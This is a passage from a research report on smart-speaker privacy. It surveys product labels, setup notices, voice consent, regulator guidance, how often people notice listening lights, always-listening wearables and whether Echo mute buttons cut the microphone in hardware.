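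The FCC resumed work on the scheme on 27 October 2026, when it asked for comments on how to run it. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists the open questions, including the label's design and placement, what the public register of products should show, and what happens to products that do not comply. Comments are due by 23 December. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* adds that the security requirements and the tests for them are unsettled. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, wants labels on products in 2027.

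The Cyber Trust Mark's QR code would lead to facts such as how long the manufacturer promises security support and how to set the device up safely, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Products would need a new certificate every three years, and the FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home cameras and products for children. These measures protect recordings from hackers but don't limit what the manufacturer does with them. A company that kept every recording indefinitely could presumably still earn the mark.

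Manufacturers have reasons to hesitate to use the mark. Wiley's lawyers point out that the FCC refused to protect participants from lawsuits, so a company that displays the mark and is then hacked could be sued over what the mark implied. The mark may also fail to persuade some shoppers, since the NIST survey found low trust in government labels, although a non-profit administers this one.

### The Carnegie Mellon label

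The most thoroughly researched privacy label for connected devices comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where Pardis Emami-Naeini led the work with Lorrie Cranor, Yuvraj Agarwal and others. They compare it to the nutrition label on food.

*Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior* (2019) reports interviews with 24 people who had bought connected, or Internet of Things (IoT), devices. Most had not thought about privacy or security before buying. They became concerned later, because of news reports, friends' opinions or something unexpected that the device did. The few who had looked for such information beforehand found it difficult or impossible to get. Interviewees ranked privacy and security high among the things that mattered in a purchase, but behind features and price. Almost all found a prototype privacy and security label useful.

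To decide what belonged on the label, the team then consulted 22 privacy and security experts in three rounds using the Delphi method. After each round, the experts saw the group's answers and could revise their own. *Ask the Experts* (2020) reports the results, along with interviews of 15 people who owned connected devices.

The experts wanted far more information than fits on a box, so the label has two layers. The first goes on the package or the product's web page. It covers how long the device will get security updates and how the owner controls access, for instance with a password. It lists each sensor, such as a microphone, and why its data is collected. It also shows whether data stays on the device or goes to the cloud, and who the company shares it with or sells it to. A QR code or web address leads to the second layer, which adds details such as retention periods.

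The split is a drawback for voice assistants because shoppers in a store would have to scan a code to find the retention period, which matters to many owners. The experts prioritized the facts they thought best conveyed risk, but smart speaker owners might rank them differently.

The four forms of disclosure differ most in what they reveal about data:

| What a shopper could learn | US bill | EU Data Act, Article 3 | Cyber Trust Mark, as planned | Carnegie Mellon label |
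|---|---|---|---|---|
| The device has a microphone | Yes, if buyers would not expect one | Indirectly, from the type of data | Not its purpose | Yes |
| Where data is stored | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| How long data is kept | No | Yes | No | Yes, on the online layer |
| Who else receives data | No | Yes, for the related service | No | Yes |
| How long security updates last | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, if passed | Yes | No | No |

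All of these disclosures depend on the company providing accurate information, and there is no guarantee that the information will stay accurate. In March 2025, for example, Amazon withdrew on-device processing, including on Echo speakers that people had already bought. A company can update the online layer of a label, but existing owners have no reason to read it again.

### Does a label change what people buy?

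Much of the evidence that labels affect purchases comes from hypothetical ones. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception* (2021), Emami-Naeini and colleagues surveyed 1,371 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for paid tasks. They asked participants to imagine buying a device, which for some was a smart speaker, and to say how individual entries from the label affected the risk they saw and their willingness to buy.

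People generally understood the label entries as the experts had intended. They saw more risk when the company sold data to third parties, and they were more willing to buy when it neither kept their data nor shared it. But an entry that lowered perceived risk did not always make the device more attractive, sometimes because of inconvenience. A label can therefore explain risk without changing what people buy, and measuring only perceived risk would overstate the label's effect on purchases.

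Participants in that survey spent no money and took no device home, so it was easy for them to say they would be less willing to buy a speaker. The label was the main thing they had to look at. A real shopper also considers the price, the sound quality, the reviews and the brand of speaker a friend already has.

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) reports a British experiment in which people chose repeatedly between products that differed in price, functions and security label. Researchers can use the trade-offs people make in this kind of study, called a discrete choice experiment, to calculate how much they would pay for a feature. Participants were more likely to pick a product with a label than one without, except when the label implied weak security. They usually valued better functions most,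 but for two of the labels they would have paid as much for security as for functions. The choices were hypothetical, and because the labels concerned security, the results are more relevant to the Cyber Trust Mark than to a label about recordings.

Emami-Naeini and colleagues ran a two-phase online study with 180 people for *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023). The study was incentive-compatible, meaning its rules gave participants a financial reason to state what a product was really worth to them. It tested five security and privacy factors, one at a time and together on a label.

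Participants would pay a significant premium for better practices. The largest premium was for cloud storage that removed identifying details from the data rather than keeping it tied to a person. The smallest was for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, in addition to a password), which participants found a nuisance. Convenience had also influenced answers in the hypothetical survey, and this agreement is some reassurance that the survey measured real preferences.

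This is the strongest evidence that a label can affect the purchase of a connected device, but the participants were 180 volunteers from an online research panel who knew they were in a study and had been led to look at the information. The study can show that people value privacy when they see it described, but not how many would look at a label in a shop. The 2019 interviews suggest that many would not, since most of those buyers had not thought about privacy when they bought their devices.

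An older experiment came closer to real shopping by having people buy inexpensive goods online. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues gave participants a search engine that could show how well each shop protected privacy. When the ratings were prominent, people tended to buy from the more protective shops and paid about 60 cents extra, or roughly 4%, on an item that cost around $15. The same percentage would add $2 to the price of a $50 speaker, but nobody has shown that it carries over from a one-off web purchase to a microphone that stays in the home for years.

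Shoppers can also act on a label only if the products differ. The premium in the 2023 study was for better storage over worse, and the researchers made sure that participants could choose between them. Someone who wants an Alexa speaker that processes speech without sending it to Amazon can no longer buy one.

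## What can be explained at setup?

A buyer who hasn't read a label can still learn about a voice assistant's data practices during setup. A smart speaker usually has no screen, so the owner sets it up through a phone app, where the company can explain what the speaker records and offer choices about it.

### The installation screens

Herakovic (2021) documented the setup of two smart speakers in a University of Michigan master's thesis, *User Perceptions and Privacy Information in the Smart Speaker Onboarding Process*. In 2020 Herakovic bought and installed an Amazon Echo Dot and a Google Nest Mini, recording each setup screen. The Echo Dot took 42 screens and the Nest Mini 73. Neither would work without an Amazon or Google account. The buyer could first try the Echo Dot about halfway through setup and the Nest Mini about three quarters of the way through, in both cases only after agreeing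 to the company's terms.

Privacy appeared in plain statements, choices, and pointers to controls such as the mute button. One Google screen stated that saving audio was the owner's choice. It linked to an 801-word notice in light grey text on dark grey, with further links that Google had not highlighted. The notice scored 13.6 on the Gunning Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, so it suited a second-year university student. A Google help page on whether spoken requests influence advertising scored 23. Another five screens promoted sponsored content or other companies' services. The speaker already obeyed the command "Hey Google, delete what I just said", but no installation screen mentioned it.

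An owner who wanted the full explanation had far more to read. Herakovic counted 24 notices relevant to the Echo Dot, totaling 43,064 words, and 46 for the Nest Mini, totaling 51,733 words, so each set is about as long as a short novel.

Both companies have since changed their apps, so the screen counts are out of date. De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026) describe more recent defaults in *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*. In September and October 2025, they set up a Google Home Mini, an Echo Dot and Siri on a MacBook Air, using new accounts and Canadian settings. Apple did not enrol new users in optional services automatically, whereas Amazon and Google only partly met this standard. Amazon kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the owner deleted them or set a time limit.

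The two speakers were older models, so these results leave out the defaults of newer services such as Alexa+ and Gemini for Home.

### The 2026 audit

De Clark and colleagues also audited the privacy settings that owners find after installation. Three evaluators scored the settings on seven usability criteria, such as whether owners could find them and undo a change. They then checked each company against the ten principles of Canada's main privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act. They gave each item 0, 1 or 2 points and settled disagreements by discussion. Finally, three people aged 18 to 24 carried out four tasks on each device while the researchers timed them.

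| | Google Home | Alexa | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability of privacy settings (out of 14) | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Canadian privacy principles (out of 20) | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Combined score (0 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Average time to turn off voice history | 95 seconds | 103 seconds | 140 seconds |
| Average time to delete stored commands | 95 seconds | 38 seconds | 100 seconds |

These scores are thin evidence for the trade-off the researchers see between ease of use and legal compliance. Google leads in usability by a single point, which it earned because a pop-up confirms each change of setting. All three devices got full marks for making privacy settings easy to find, but the evaluators checked only whether the main menu led to them. The young adults had more trouble finding them. One went into the wrong Google submenu twice, and others struggled with Siri because its voice history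 setting was outside the Siri menu. Participants also learned that turning off Alexa's voice history might not take effect for up to 36 hours, which made them doubt that it worked.

De Clark and colleagues' audit traced data from capture, through transmission and storage, to deletion. All three devices use a light or an on-screen waveform to show that they are recording, but none shows when the company is keeping, sharing or deleting the data. Owners have to rely on settings menus and policy pages for that. The researchers recommend plain summaries during installation, retention periods stated beside the relevant setting, and labels showing whether a change applies to one device or the whole account, but they did not test whether these would help.

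### Herakovic's experiment

Herakovic tested a change to the installation screens with 13 people who had never owned a smart speaker. Because of the pandemic, they took part over Zoom, using a clickable copy of Google's app that also simulated the speaker. Herakovic shortened the process because pilot tests showed that 73 screens would not fit into an hour. Six people used a version close to Google's original. The other seven used one that differed only in its list of example voice commands, which included three about privacy. These let users ask what types of information the speaker recorded, ask what it had collected about them in the past 30 days, or delete everything they had said that day. All 13 thought aloud as they went, and Herakovic interviewed them afterwards.

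The privacy commands had no measurable effect because hardly anyone used them. Three of the seven people noticed them, and only one tried any. That person chose the deletion command, whose reply confirmed the deletion but explained nothing about data. So nobody in the second group learned anything from the commands that could change their interview answers, and Herakovic analysed the two groups together. The experiment shows that the commands were easy to miss in that position, but it cannot show whether hearing the replies would have improved anyone's understanding.

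The privacy commands were at the bottom of the last screen, where people had to scroll to see them. By then participants wanted to finish, and they did not think the commands applied to them yet. When Herakovic showed them the screen again during the interviews, 10 of the 13 said they would find the commands useful. That is weak evidence of demand, since the researcher had chosen to show them that screen. Some would have preferred to read the answers on their phones.

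Participants remembered some of the controls they had seen during installation. When asked how they could protect their privacy, eight mentioned the screens where they had agreed to something or opted in, and six mentioned the mute button, which they had used, though two of the six did not trust it. Herakovic did not test participants' knowledge before the session, so it is unclear how much of this they learned from the installation.

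After seeing the same screens, most people misunderstood when the speaker collects data. Eleven participants thought it collected data all the time, and only three correctly said it did so when somebody used the wake word. The prototype may have added to the confusion, because it had no light to show when it was listening. No participants named themselves among the people with access to the recordings, even though the app had explained that owners could play and delete them.

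Most participants also read very little. Ten used the "Next" button to get past screens they found confusing, and one described a few of the screens as "a bunch of words" that could be skipped with the button. Nobody opened the privacy policy or the terms of service. Six mistook a screen titled "Set up Google Assistant" for the policy or terms, although it did not ask for agreement. People found the headings on that screen useful for skimming but the text too vague to tell them much.

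### Notice and consent by voice

A spoken explanation would suit a device without a screen, but speech is slow and people cannot skim it. Alexa already asks for one kind of consent by voice. Since 2021, Amazon has let skills, which are other companies' apps for Alexa, request personal data during a conversation. In Amazon's example, a customer asks a ride-hailing skill for a car. Alexa then asks for permission to share the customer's name, location and phone number, and the customer answers "I approve" or "no". Previously, the customer had to open the Alexa app to agree.

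Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, point out several problems with how Alexa asks for permission by voice. Alexa prompts again after eight seconds of silence, so people feel they must decide quickly. They have already put effort into what they asked the skill to do, and refusing permission will probably end the interaction. The sample exchange takes about 20 seconds but leaves out who runs the skill, and Amazon relies on the skill to explain accurately how it will use the data. Alexa also uses the same voice for its own questions and for the skill's, so a dishonest skill could imitate the official request. At the time of their analysis, people could give permission by voice but had to withdraw it in the app.

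The researchers based these criticisms on Amazon's documentation and earlier studies, and did not test the feature with users. They also cite smartphone research in which people granted more permissions when apps asked during a task, particularly if the app gave a poor reason or none. That is an argument for asking at setup, when people are not in the middle of a task.

The same researchers then used the Delphi method, as Carnegie Mellon's team did for its label, to put 41 possible requirements for spoken consent to eight experts from universities, industry and public policy. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023) reports that seven requirements scored highly for relevance, feasibility and ease of use. Four cover the conversation, in which the voice assistant should use a different voice from the skill's, require a clear "yes", explain how to withdraw consent, and mention any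 tracking on the platform or elsewhere online. The other three are a voice command for withdrawing consent, a published privacy policy for every skill involved, and regular checks by the platform to ensure that links to these policies work.

The experts could not agree on whether Alexa should say aloud who receives the data, why, and how long they keep it. They thought this information mattered but might make the request too long to be usable. A spoken notice could therefore easily leave out the retention period, which many smart speaker owners get wrong.

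One proposal would have owners set general rules at setup, such as never sharing an email address, which the voice assistant would apply to later requests. The experts liked the idea of fewer interruptions. But under European law consent must be specific and informed, and an owner who agrees in advance to share their location with any transport skill cannot know which companies will ask for it or what they will do with it. Seymour and colleagues therefore recommend changing the law to give third parties more scope to consent on a user's behalf. They also want platforms such as Amazon to take more responsibility for the skills they host, and to stop presenting a request as a choice when the company could legally collect the data anyway.

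### What the law requires

European Union law requires companies to explain their data practices by the time recording starts. Under Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects personal data from someone must tell them at that time why it wants the data, how long it will keep it and what rights they have. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Britain's version of the regulation imposes the same basic duties.

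The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied these rules to voice assistants in *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). The guidelines show how regulators interpret the law but do not change it. A company must inform people at setup even if the device has no screen, and the Board recommends developing spoken interfaces for this. Users should be able to replay a spoken notice. The Board also objects to accounts that combine a voice assistant with services such as email and video, because the resulting privacy policies are too long. In its example, a company breaks the transparency rules by making customers accept a 30-page policy.

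Under the guidelines, a device should also make clear at all times after installation, in both sound and light, whether it is listening locally or sending audio to the company, so that blind and deaf people can tell too. The Board also considers it unlawful to keep recordings simply until the user asks for their deletion. On that reading, explaining indefinite retention better at setup would not make it legal in Europe. De Clark and colleagues found such retention on Alexa, but their installation was in Canada and does not show what Amazon does with European recordings.

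The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its final *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2026), which covers smart speakers, on 11 June 2026. The accompanying statement, *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026), describes transparency as "more than a privacy notice" and calls for plain explanations at relevant points throughout a product's use. It also calls for protective default settings and consent that people can withdraw as easily as they gave it. Alexa's spoken consent in 2022 would not have met the expectation on withdrawal.

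The ICO's June 2025 consultation draft covered timing in detail in the chapter *How should we tell people what we're doing?*. It said companies must give privacy information when they collect personal data, and should at least do so during setup and when the product starts working. They could also do so when someone visits the product's website, adds an account, turns on a feature or receives an update that changes how the company uses data. The draft included a speaker that answers privacy questions aloud, similar to Herakovic's commands. The ICO later added more illustrations for shared devices, advice on assistive technology and an example of how to request permissions, according to *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services*.

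*ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, highlights the ICO's support for "positive friction", which means deliberately slowing people down when they make a choice about their data. This might help people like Herakovic's participants, who pressed "Next" to escape confusing screens. But it would also lengthen an installation they already wanted to finish, and Herakovic's study cannot show whether they would read more or only become more impatient.

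### One person, once

A setup notice, however good, would reach only the person holding the phone. The European Board wants companies to inform registered, unregistered and accidental users. CMS's *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants*, a law firm's summary, defines accidental users as people who use a device unknowingly, for instance because they have not noticed it. The Board acknowledges that informing everyone in time "could be especially difficult to fulfil in practice". The ICO's draft suggested separate accounts for members of a household, and a home hub whose privacy settings anyone could open without an account. That would help a flatmate, but a dinner guest would have to know that the hub was there and think of checking it.

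People may also forget what they read during installation, or never take it in. *Think your smart toaster is just making toast?* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey for the ICO in which only 14% of 2,080 UK adults said they clearly understood how their smart devices collect and use their data. The figure covers all kinds of smart device and is self-reported, so it doesn't measure how well any installation process works.

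A software update can also make a setup notice wrong. Someone who installed an Echo in 2024 and chose on-device speech processing lost that option in March 2025. People who set up an Alexa speaker and later join Alexa+ get Follow Up Mode, which Amazon may not have mentioned during setup.

One answer is to repeat the explanation. Seymour and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a voice assistant could check in with people weeks or months after they consent. Herakovic's prototype offered to remind people every 30 days what the speaker had collected, but no participant got far enough to hear the offer. The experts in the 2023 study mostly opposed renewing consent regularly, because people would tire of it and stop paying attention.

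As a less frequent alternative, the ICO's draft describes companies contacting people only when something changes. In its example, a few weeks after setting up a baby monitor, the owners receive a phone notification that an update will change how the company uses some of their data, with a link to an explanation. For a smart speaker, the notification would normally go to the account holder's phone, so other people in the home would depend on that person to pass it on.

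## Do people notice and understand a listening light?

Anyone in the room can see a light on a smart speaker, including a guest who never saw the setup screens. But the light helps only if people notice it and know what it means, and experiments on laptops and phones suggest that they often do neither.

### What the lights mean

On an Amazon Echo, a blue light means Alexa has detected its wake word or is working on a request. A red light means the microphone is off. A pulsing yellow light signals a message or notification, and a pulsing green light signals a call. Google's Nest Mini shows white dots when it has woken and orange dots when its microphone is off. Apple's HomePod shows a moving pattern of colours while Siri is active.

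People who have never looked up these colours could easily get them backwards. Video cameras have long used a red light to show that they are recording, but on an Echo a red light means the microphone is off. Orange means "microphone off" on a Nest Mini and "microphone in use" on an iPhone.

Phones use small dots at the top of the screen. Apple added them in iOS 14, with orange for the microphone and green for the camera, according to Gadget Hacks' *Here's Why You're Always Seeing Green & Orange Dots on Your iPhone*. Google followed in Android 12. Android's documentation page *Privacy indicators* says the system counts the microphone as active while an app is using it and for up to five seconds afterwards, and that tapping the indicator shows which app used it. Neither phone shows a dot while waiting for its wake word, because the dot would then be on almost all the time.

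Speakers have the same gap. An Echo with its light off looks the same whether it is waiting for "Alexa" or unplugged. No light shows afterwards whether the company kept the recording. To distinguish local listening from sending audio, as the European Data Protection Board wants, a speaker would need a second light that is on nearly all the time.

### How many people notice

Nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how many people notice a smart speaker's light when they are not expecting it. The best evidence on noticing comes from laptops and phones, which people have right in front of them.

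Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, tested the light beside a laptop's webcam. They invited 98 people aged 18 to 72 to a university laboratory and told them the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each participant read a text, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk. At a random moment the webcam recorded for 10 seconds with its blue light on. Participants then took a short paper test on the desk in front of the laptop, and the webcam recorded them again.

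Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened. Of the 98 participants, 27 mentioned the light or the webcam for the computer task, and none did for the paper test. When the researchers then offered a list of possible events, such as a flickering screen or a light above the screen, 44 people ticked the light for the computer task and 5 for the paper test. The webcam recordings showed similar numbers, with 46 of 94 people looking into the camera during the computer task and 4 during the paper test. Everyone who looked up from the computer task did so within four seconds.

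Each measure is imperfect, since people may forget to mention a light, tick it as a guess, or glance at the camera by chance. Together, the measures suggest that roughly 28% to 49% of people noticed the light while using the computer, and 5% or fewer noticed it while working beside the computer. The second figure probably applies better to smart speakers, which usually stand off to one side while people cook, talk or watch television. Everyone took the paper test second, but the researchers found no sign that the order affected how many people noticed the webcam light.

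The dots on phones did worse. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2023), 122 Android users did four tasks in a simulation of Android on their own phones. Everyone first read Google's description of the dots and tried a demonstration, so they all knew about the dots. In two of the tasks the app had an obvious reason to use the microphone or camera, such as a voice call, and in the other two it had none. For instance, the simulated Spotify app used the microphone while participants looked for a song, and the dot was the only sign of it.

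During the voice call, 47 of the 63 people who had the dot realised that the app was using the microphone, compared with 35 of the 57 who did not have it, but that difference could have been due to chance. Only 2 of 57 people noticed hidden microphone use in the Spotify task, and only 4 of 63 noticed hidden camera use. Of the 33 participants who already saw the dots in daily life because their own phones ran Android 12 or later, only 4 noticed hidden use of the camera or microphone.

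The same contrast applies to voice assistants. An owner who says "Alexa" and gets an answer doesn't need the light to know that the speaker has recorded the request. During a false activation, the light may be the only sign, as the dot was in the Spotify task.

People also look at the dot less when they are busy. Guerra, Milanese and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, tracked the eyes of 29 students who took quizzes and played games on a phone while an indicator appeared for eight seconds. On average, the students looked at the area around the standard indicator for just under a second during a quiz and not at all during a game. For a pulsing disk, the averages were about 2.1 seconds and 0.2 seconds. These figures are rough because they count any gaze within 250 pixels of the indicator, and they don't show how many students looked.

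### Louder signals

Larger signals work much better. In a second experiment with 81 people, Portnoff and colleagues showed some participants a translucent red camera symbol that filled the screen, blinked three times and then shrank into a corner. Guerra and Scalabrino's team tested a pop-up message on 38 people. It showed a red icon, named the app using the microphone or camera, and added moving red bands at the sides of the screen.

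| Signal | What people were doing | Noticed, without prompting | Noticed, when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam light (first experiment) | Using the computer | 28% | 45% |
| Webcam light (first experiment) | Paper test beside the computer | 0% | 5% |
| Red camera symbol | Watching a video | 66% | 93% |
| Red camera symbol | Paper test beside the computer | 41% | 59% |
| Android dot (first experiment) | Looking for a song, microphone in hidden use | Not measured | 4% |
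| Android pop-up | Looking for a song, microphone in hidden use | Not measured | 58% |

The Android rows come from small groups, and the pop-up figure is 11 people out of 19. In that second experiment, 4 of the 19 people with the ordinary dot noticed it, a higher share than in the first experiment, possibly because some of them had already taken part in it. The gap between the dot and the pop-up is still wide, especially for hidden camera use, which 16 of 19 people noticed with the pop-up and none noticed with the dot.

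These results don't transfer easily to a speaker, which has no screen to fill. A speaker could flash its light, but a blinking webcam light did no better than a steady one in a pilot test by Portnoff and colleagues. Their hardware allowed only one blink every two seconds, so faster blinking might have helped.

Sound is the obvious alternative to a light on a device that people hear more than they look at, but people miss sounds too. In an experiment reported in *Aware* (2016), malicious software secretly took a photo while participants, mostly students, browsed the internet. Only 18% noticed that the phone had played a camera shutter sound, although 62% were worried about misuse of their phone's camera. People might notice a beep from a speaker in a quiet kitchen more often, and it would reach those facing the other way. It would also play at every request, which may be one reason hardly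 any of the Google owners in Malkin's survey had turned the sound on.

### Noticing is not understanding

Of the 44 people in the first webcam experiment who ticked the answer about the light for the computer task, 20 did not also tick "The webcam began recording". Some may not have realised they could choose more than one answer. Even so, many people seem to have seen a light come on beside a camera without concluding that the camera was recording them.

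The red symbol did not fix this. It more than doubled the share of people who noticed something during the video, but only 25% of those shown the symbol reported that the webcam had started recording, compared with 38% of those shown only the light. That difference could be due to chance. Several people saw the symbol but did not recognise it as a camera, and one described "a few red arrows or shapes". A more visible light on a speaker could similarly attract attention without people understanding what it means.

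Guerra and Scalabrino's team tested whether distraction alone explained why people missed the hidden microphone use. After each task, they showed participants still pictures of the screens they had just used, including the one with the dot. Of the 55 people who had missed it, only 4 picked the right picture. Most failed even when they had nothing else to do, so the dot is probably too small, or people don't connect it strongly enough with a microphone.

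People who notice a light at the wrong moment tend to find an innocent explanation. Portnoff and colleagues also surveyed 492 webcam owners online. Nineteen had seen the light come on when they were not using the camera, and 18 of them put it down to normal behaviour or human error. The other had ransomware, which had turned on the webcam to frighten its victim. With a smart speaker, the innocent explanation is usually right, because a false activation is a mistake, not an attack. But an owner who dismisses the light is unlikely to open the app and delete the recording.

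### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation shows how many accidental recordings a household might see. It is illustrative only, because it combines a laboratory rate, two assumptions about the household and noticing rates from a different device.

Suppose an Echo with the wake word "Alexa" stands near a television that plays for three hours a day. In the tests by Schönherr and colleagues, that wake word produced 100 false activations in 312 hours of audio. In a month with 90 hours of television, the household would have 90 × 100 ÷ 312, or about 29 false activations. Suppose also that the speaker is in somebody's field of view a third of the time. The light would then come on in view about 10 times. How many of those 10 anyone notices depends on the rate taken from the webcam experiment:

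| Noticing rate | Situation in the webcam experiment | Seen, out of 29 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Using the computer, asked directly | About 4 |
| 28% | Using the computer, not prompted | About 3 |
| 5% | Working on paper beside it, asked directly | About 1 every two months |

Even with the speaker in view the whole time, the household would notice 13 out of 29 at the highest rate and miss more than half.

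The true numbers could be lower, because the webcam light stayed on for 10 seconds and many false activations end after a second or two. They could also be higher, because an Echo's light is larger than a webcam's, several people may be in the room, and Alexa sometimes answers aloud. Most homes probably have fewer false activations than this, which would lower the number of recordings but not the share that people notice.

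### Visitors

The noticing rates above come from people sitting at the device they were using. Visitors may not even know that there is a speaker in the room.

For *I would have to evaluate their objections* (2021), Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues held five focus groups with 21 people, then surveyed 386 US adults chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. In the survey, 81% had encountered someone else's voice assistant, most often in the home of a friend or relative. Many others may have done so without realising. "I never really notice or pay attention," one respondent wrote, and a focus-group participant pointed out that devices can be hidden.

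Hosts do not seem to tell visitors about their smart speakers. *Owning and Sharing* (Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea, 2021) reports interviews with 19 people in Britain, mostly students. Ten lived with a speaker and nine had come across one as visitors. None of the 19 mentioned telling a visitor about a speaker or being told about one, although two visitors had gone to see a friend's or relative's new device. About half the visitors had noticed the speaker immediately because it was in a prominent place. Others found out when the owner spoke to it. One person who lived with an Echo said that visitors did not know about it because of where it stood, and in that position its light would not help them either.

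Not all visitors mind smart devices. Cobb's respondents weighed privacy against usefulness for four types of device in five situations, such as a neighbour's home or a holiday rental. They disliked the device's presence in only 20% of answers and appreciated it in nearly half. The British interviewees accepted speakers in shared spaces such as living rooms but clearly disliked them in bedrooms, bathrooms and guest rooms. One visitor felt uncomfortable near a speaker anywhere, unless there was a clear notice of its presence and a promise not to use the data.

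The focus groups also sketched solutions. In one drawing, a switch at the front door turned off every connected device in the house, and the owner announced where the devices were. A large sign marked a camera, colour on the floor showed how far it could see, and a notice on an inner door advised people to shut it because the room had a microphone. The drawing was partly a joke, since it also offered guests tin-foil hats. But its serious elements would inform visitors on arrival, in time to choose another room or ask for the speaker to be unplugged, whereas a speaker's light comes on only after recording has begun.

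A simple, permanent sign may suit visitors better than a flash of light. In *PriView*, Prange, Shams and colleagues (2021) explored ways to show people which devices around them collect data, partly using virtual-reality mock-ups of places such as a rental apartment. The 24 participants in their laboratory study preferred simple indicators that stayed visible, with more detail on request.

A visitor who notices a speaker and objects still depends on the owner. Cobb and colleagues found that some owners would not accommodate an uncomfortable guest, while others would expect the guest to name a specific concern and then decide whether it was valid. A light could help start that conversation, but a guest who doesn't know what the light means will have trouble naming the concern.

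### Devices that listen all day

All these lights are designed for devices that record only occasionally, so that a change in the light marks a change in what the device is doing. Some newer products do not work that way. *Watch what you say* (Whittaker, 2026) describes two features that Apple announced for newer Apple Watches in September 2026. Live Rewind shows the wearer a transcript of the last 15 seconds of sound around them. Siri Recap listens throughout the day and turns conversations into a written summary on the wearer's iPhone. The watch listens to everyone within earshot while the feature is on.

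Apple says that neither feature records or stores audio, and that it encrypts the summaries so that not even Apple can read them. These measures protect against Apple and hackers, but they do less for the other people in the conversation, whose words may now exist as notes on somebody else's phone. The notes may also be inaccurate. EPIC's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026) links to a CNN reporter's trial of Siri Recap, headlined as an account of what the feature got "right — and very wrong".

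An indicator like the Echo's would not work for Live Rewind. To show a transcript of the last 15 seconds, the watch must already have captured them, so a light that came on when the wearer asked for the transcript would alert people only after they had spoken. To warn them in time, the light would have to stay on whenever the feature was on, which for some wearers could be all day.

Someone meeting the wearer for the first time could learn from an always-on light that the watch is listening. But people who see the light every day would probably stop noticing it, and it could not show them which conversations end up in a summary. If it went off, they could learn that the wearer had paused the feature. A watch is also a poor place for a light, since a sleeve can hide it and people in conversation tend to look at each other's faces.

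Smart glasses put the light where others are more likely to look, but the wearer can cover it. According to *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* (Littlechild, 2026), Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603 would ban the manufacture or sale in the state of glasses and other wearable recording devices without a visual indicator. The bill defines this as a light or device showing that the wearer "is capturing sound or video". It would also ban using a secondary device to stop the indicator from working, though it isn't clear that a strip of tape would count as a device.

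The definition could matter for products like Apple's, because a company might argue that a watch that turns speech into text without storing audio does not record anybody. The word "capturing" is broader and would more naturally include such a watch. The bill would not affect smart speakers, because people do not wear them. On 5 June 2026 it was still awaiting a report from a committee of the state's House of Representatives and was far from becoming law.

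Besides the light, House Bill 2603 would require wearers to get specific permission from anyone they recorded, with narrow exceptions such as police officers in a lawful criminal investigation. Shops would have to give buyers a separate document explaining the rules on consent and indicators. Whittaker reports that some US states already require everyone's consent to a recording, and that lawyers quoted by Bloomberg think Apple's features may conflict with those laws. Apple has not explained how people near a watch can opt out.

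A permission rule would also change the light's purpose. People the wearer has asked would already know about the recording, whether or not they would have noticed a light. They could use the light to check that the device stops when they say no.

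## Can a light or a mute button be trusted?

Someone who mutes a smart speaker before a private conversation usually has only a red light to show that the microphone is off, and the light's reliability depends on the device's wiring.

The light and the microphone can share a circuit, so that the light comes on only when the microphone has lost power. If software controls them separately, the light matches the microphone's state only as long as the software works properly and nobody has tampered with it. The two designs look the same from outside. *Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers have bypassed a software-controlled webcam light.

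### Inside the speaker

Amazon says the microphone button on an Echo is a hardware mute with its own red light, but an owner can't check this without opening the speaker.

The blogger behind Electronupdate opened an Echo Flex, a small Echo that plugs straight into a wall socket. Wearable Reviews' *Is the Amazon Echo Flex mute button real or fake?* (2021) reproduces the findings. The blogger followed the wiring from the mute button to some tiny chips, then stripped off their casings to see the circuits inside. Hackaday's *Is Your Echo Flex Listening?* (2021) identifies the chips as a Schmitt trigger, a flip-flop and a NAND gate, which are basic logic parts that run no software. A Schmitt trigger turns the untidy electrical signal from a button press into a clean pulse. A flip-flop holds one of two states, such as muted or unmuted, until another pulse arrives, and a NAND gate combines signals.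 The blogger concluded that the microphones have no power while the button glows red.

If that is right, a hacker who took over the Flex's software probably could not listen through its microphones while the red light was on. Neither account shows whether the software could switch the microphones back on. If it did, the red light should go out, but the owner would have to notice.

An earlier teardown, Hackaday's *Taking A Peek Inside Amazon’s Latest Dot* (2019), found a similar part in an Echo Dot. The part, a flip-flop, appears to cut the audio feed from the speaker's four microphones. That would interrupt the signal instead of the power, which also counts as a hardware mute. Both products are several years old, so the owner of a current Echo mostly relies on Amazon's statement until somebody takes that model apart.

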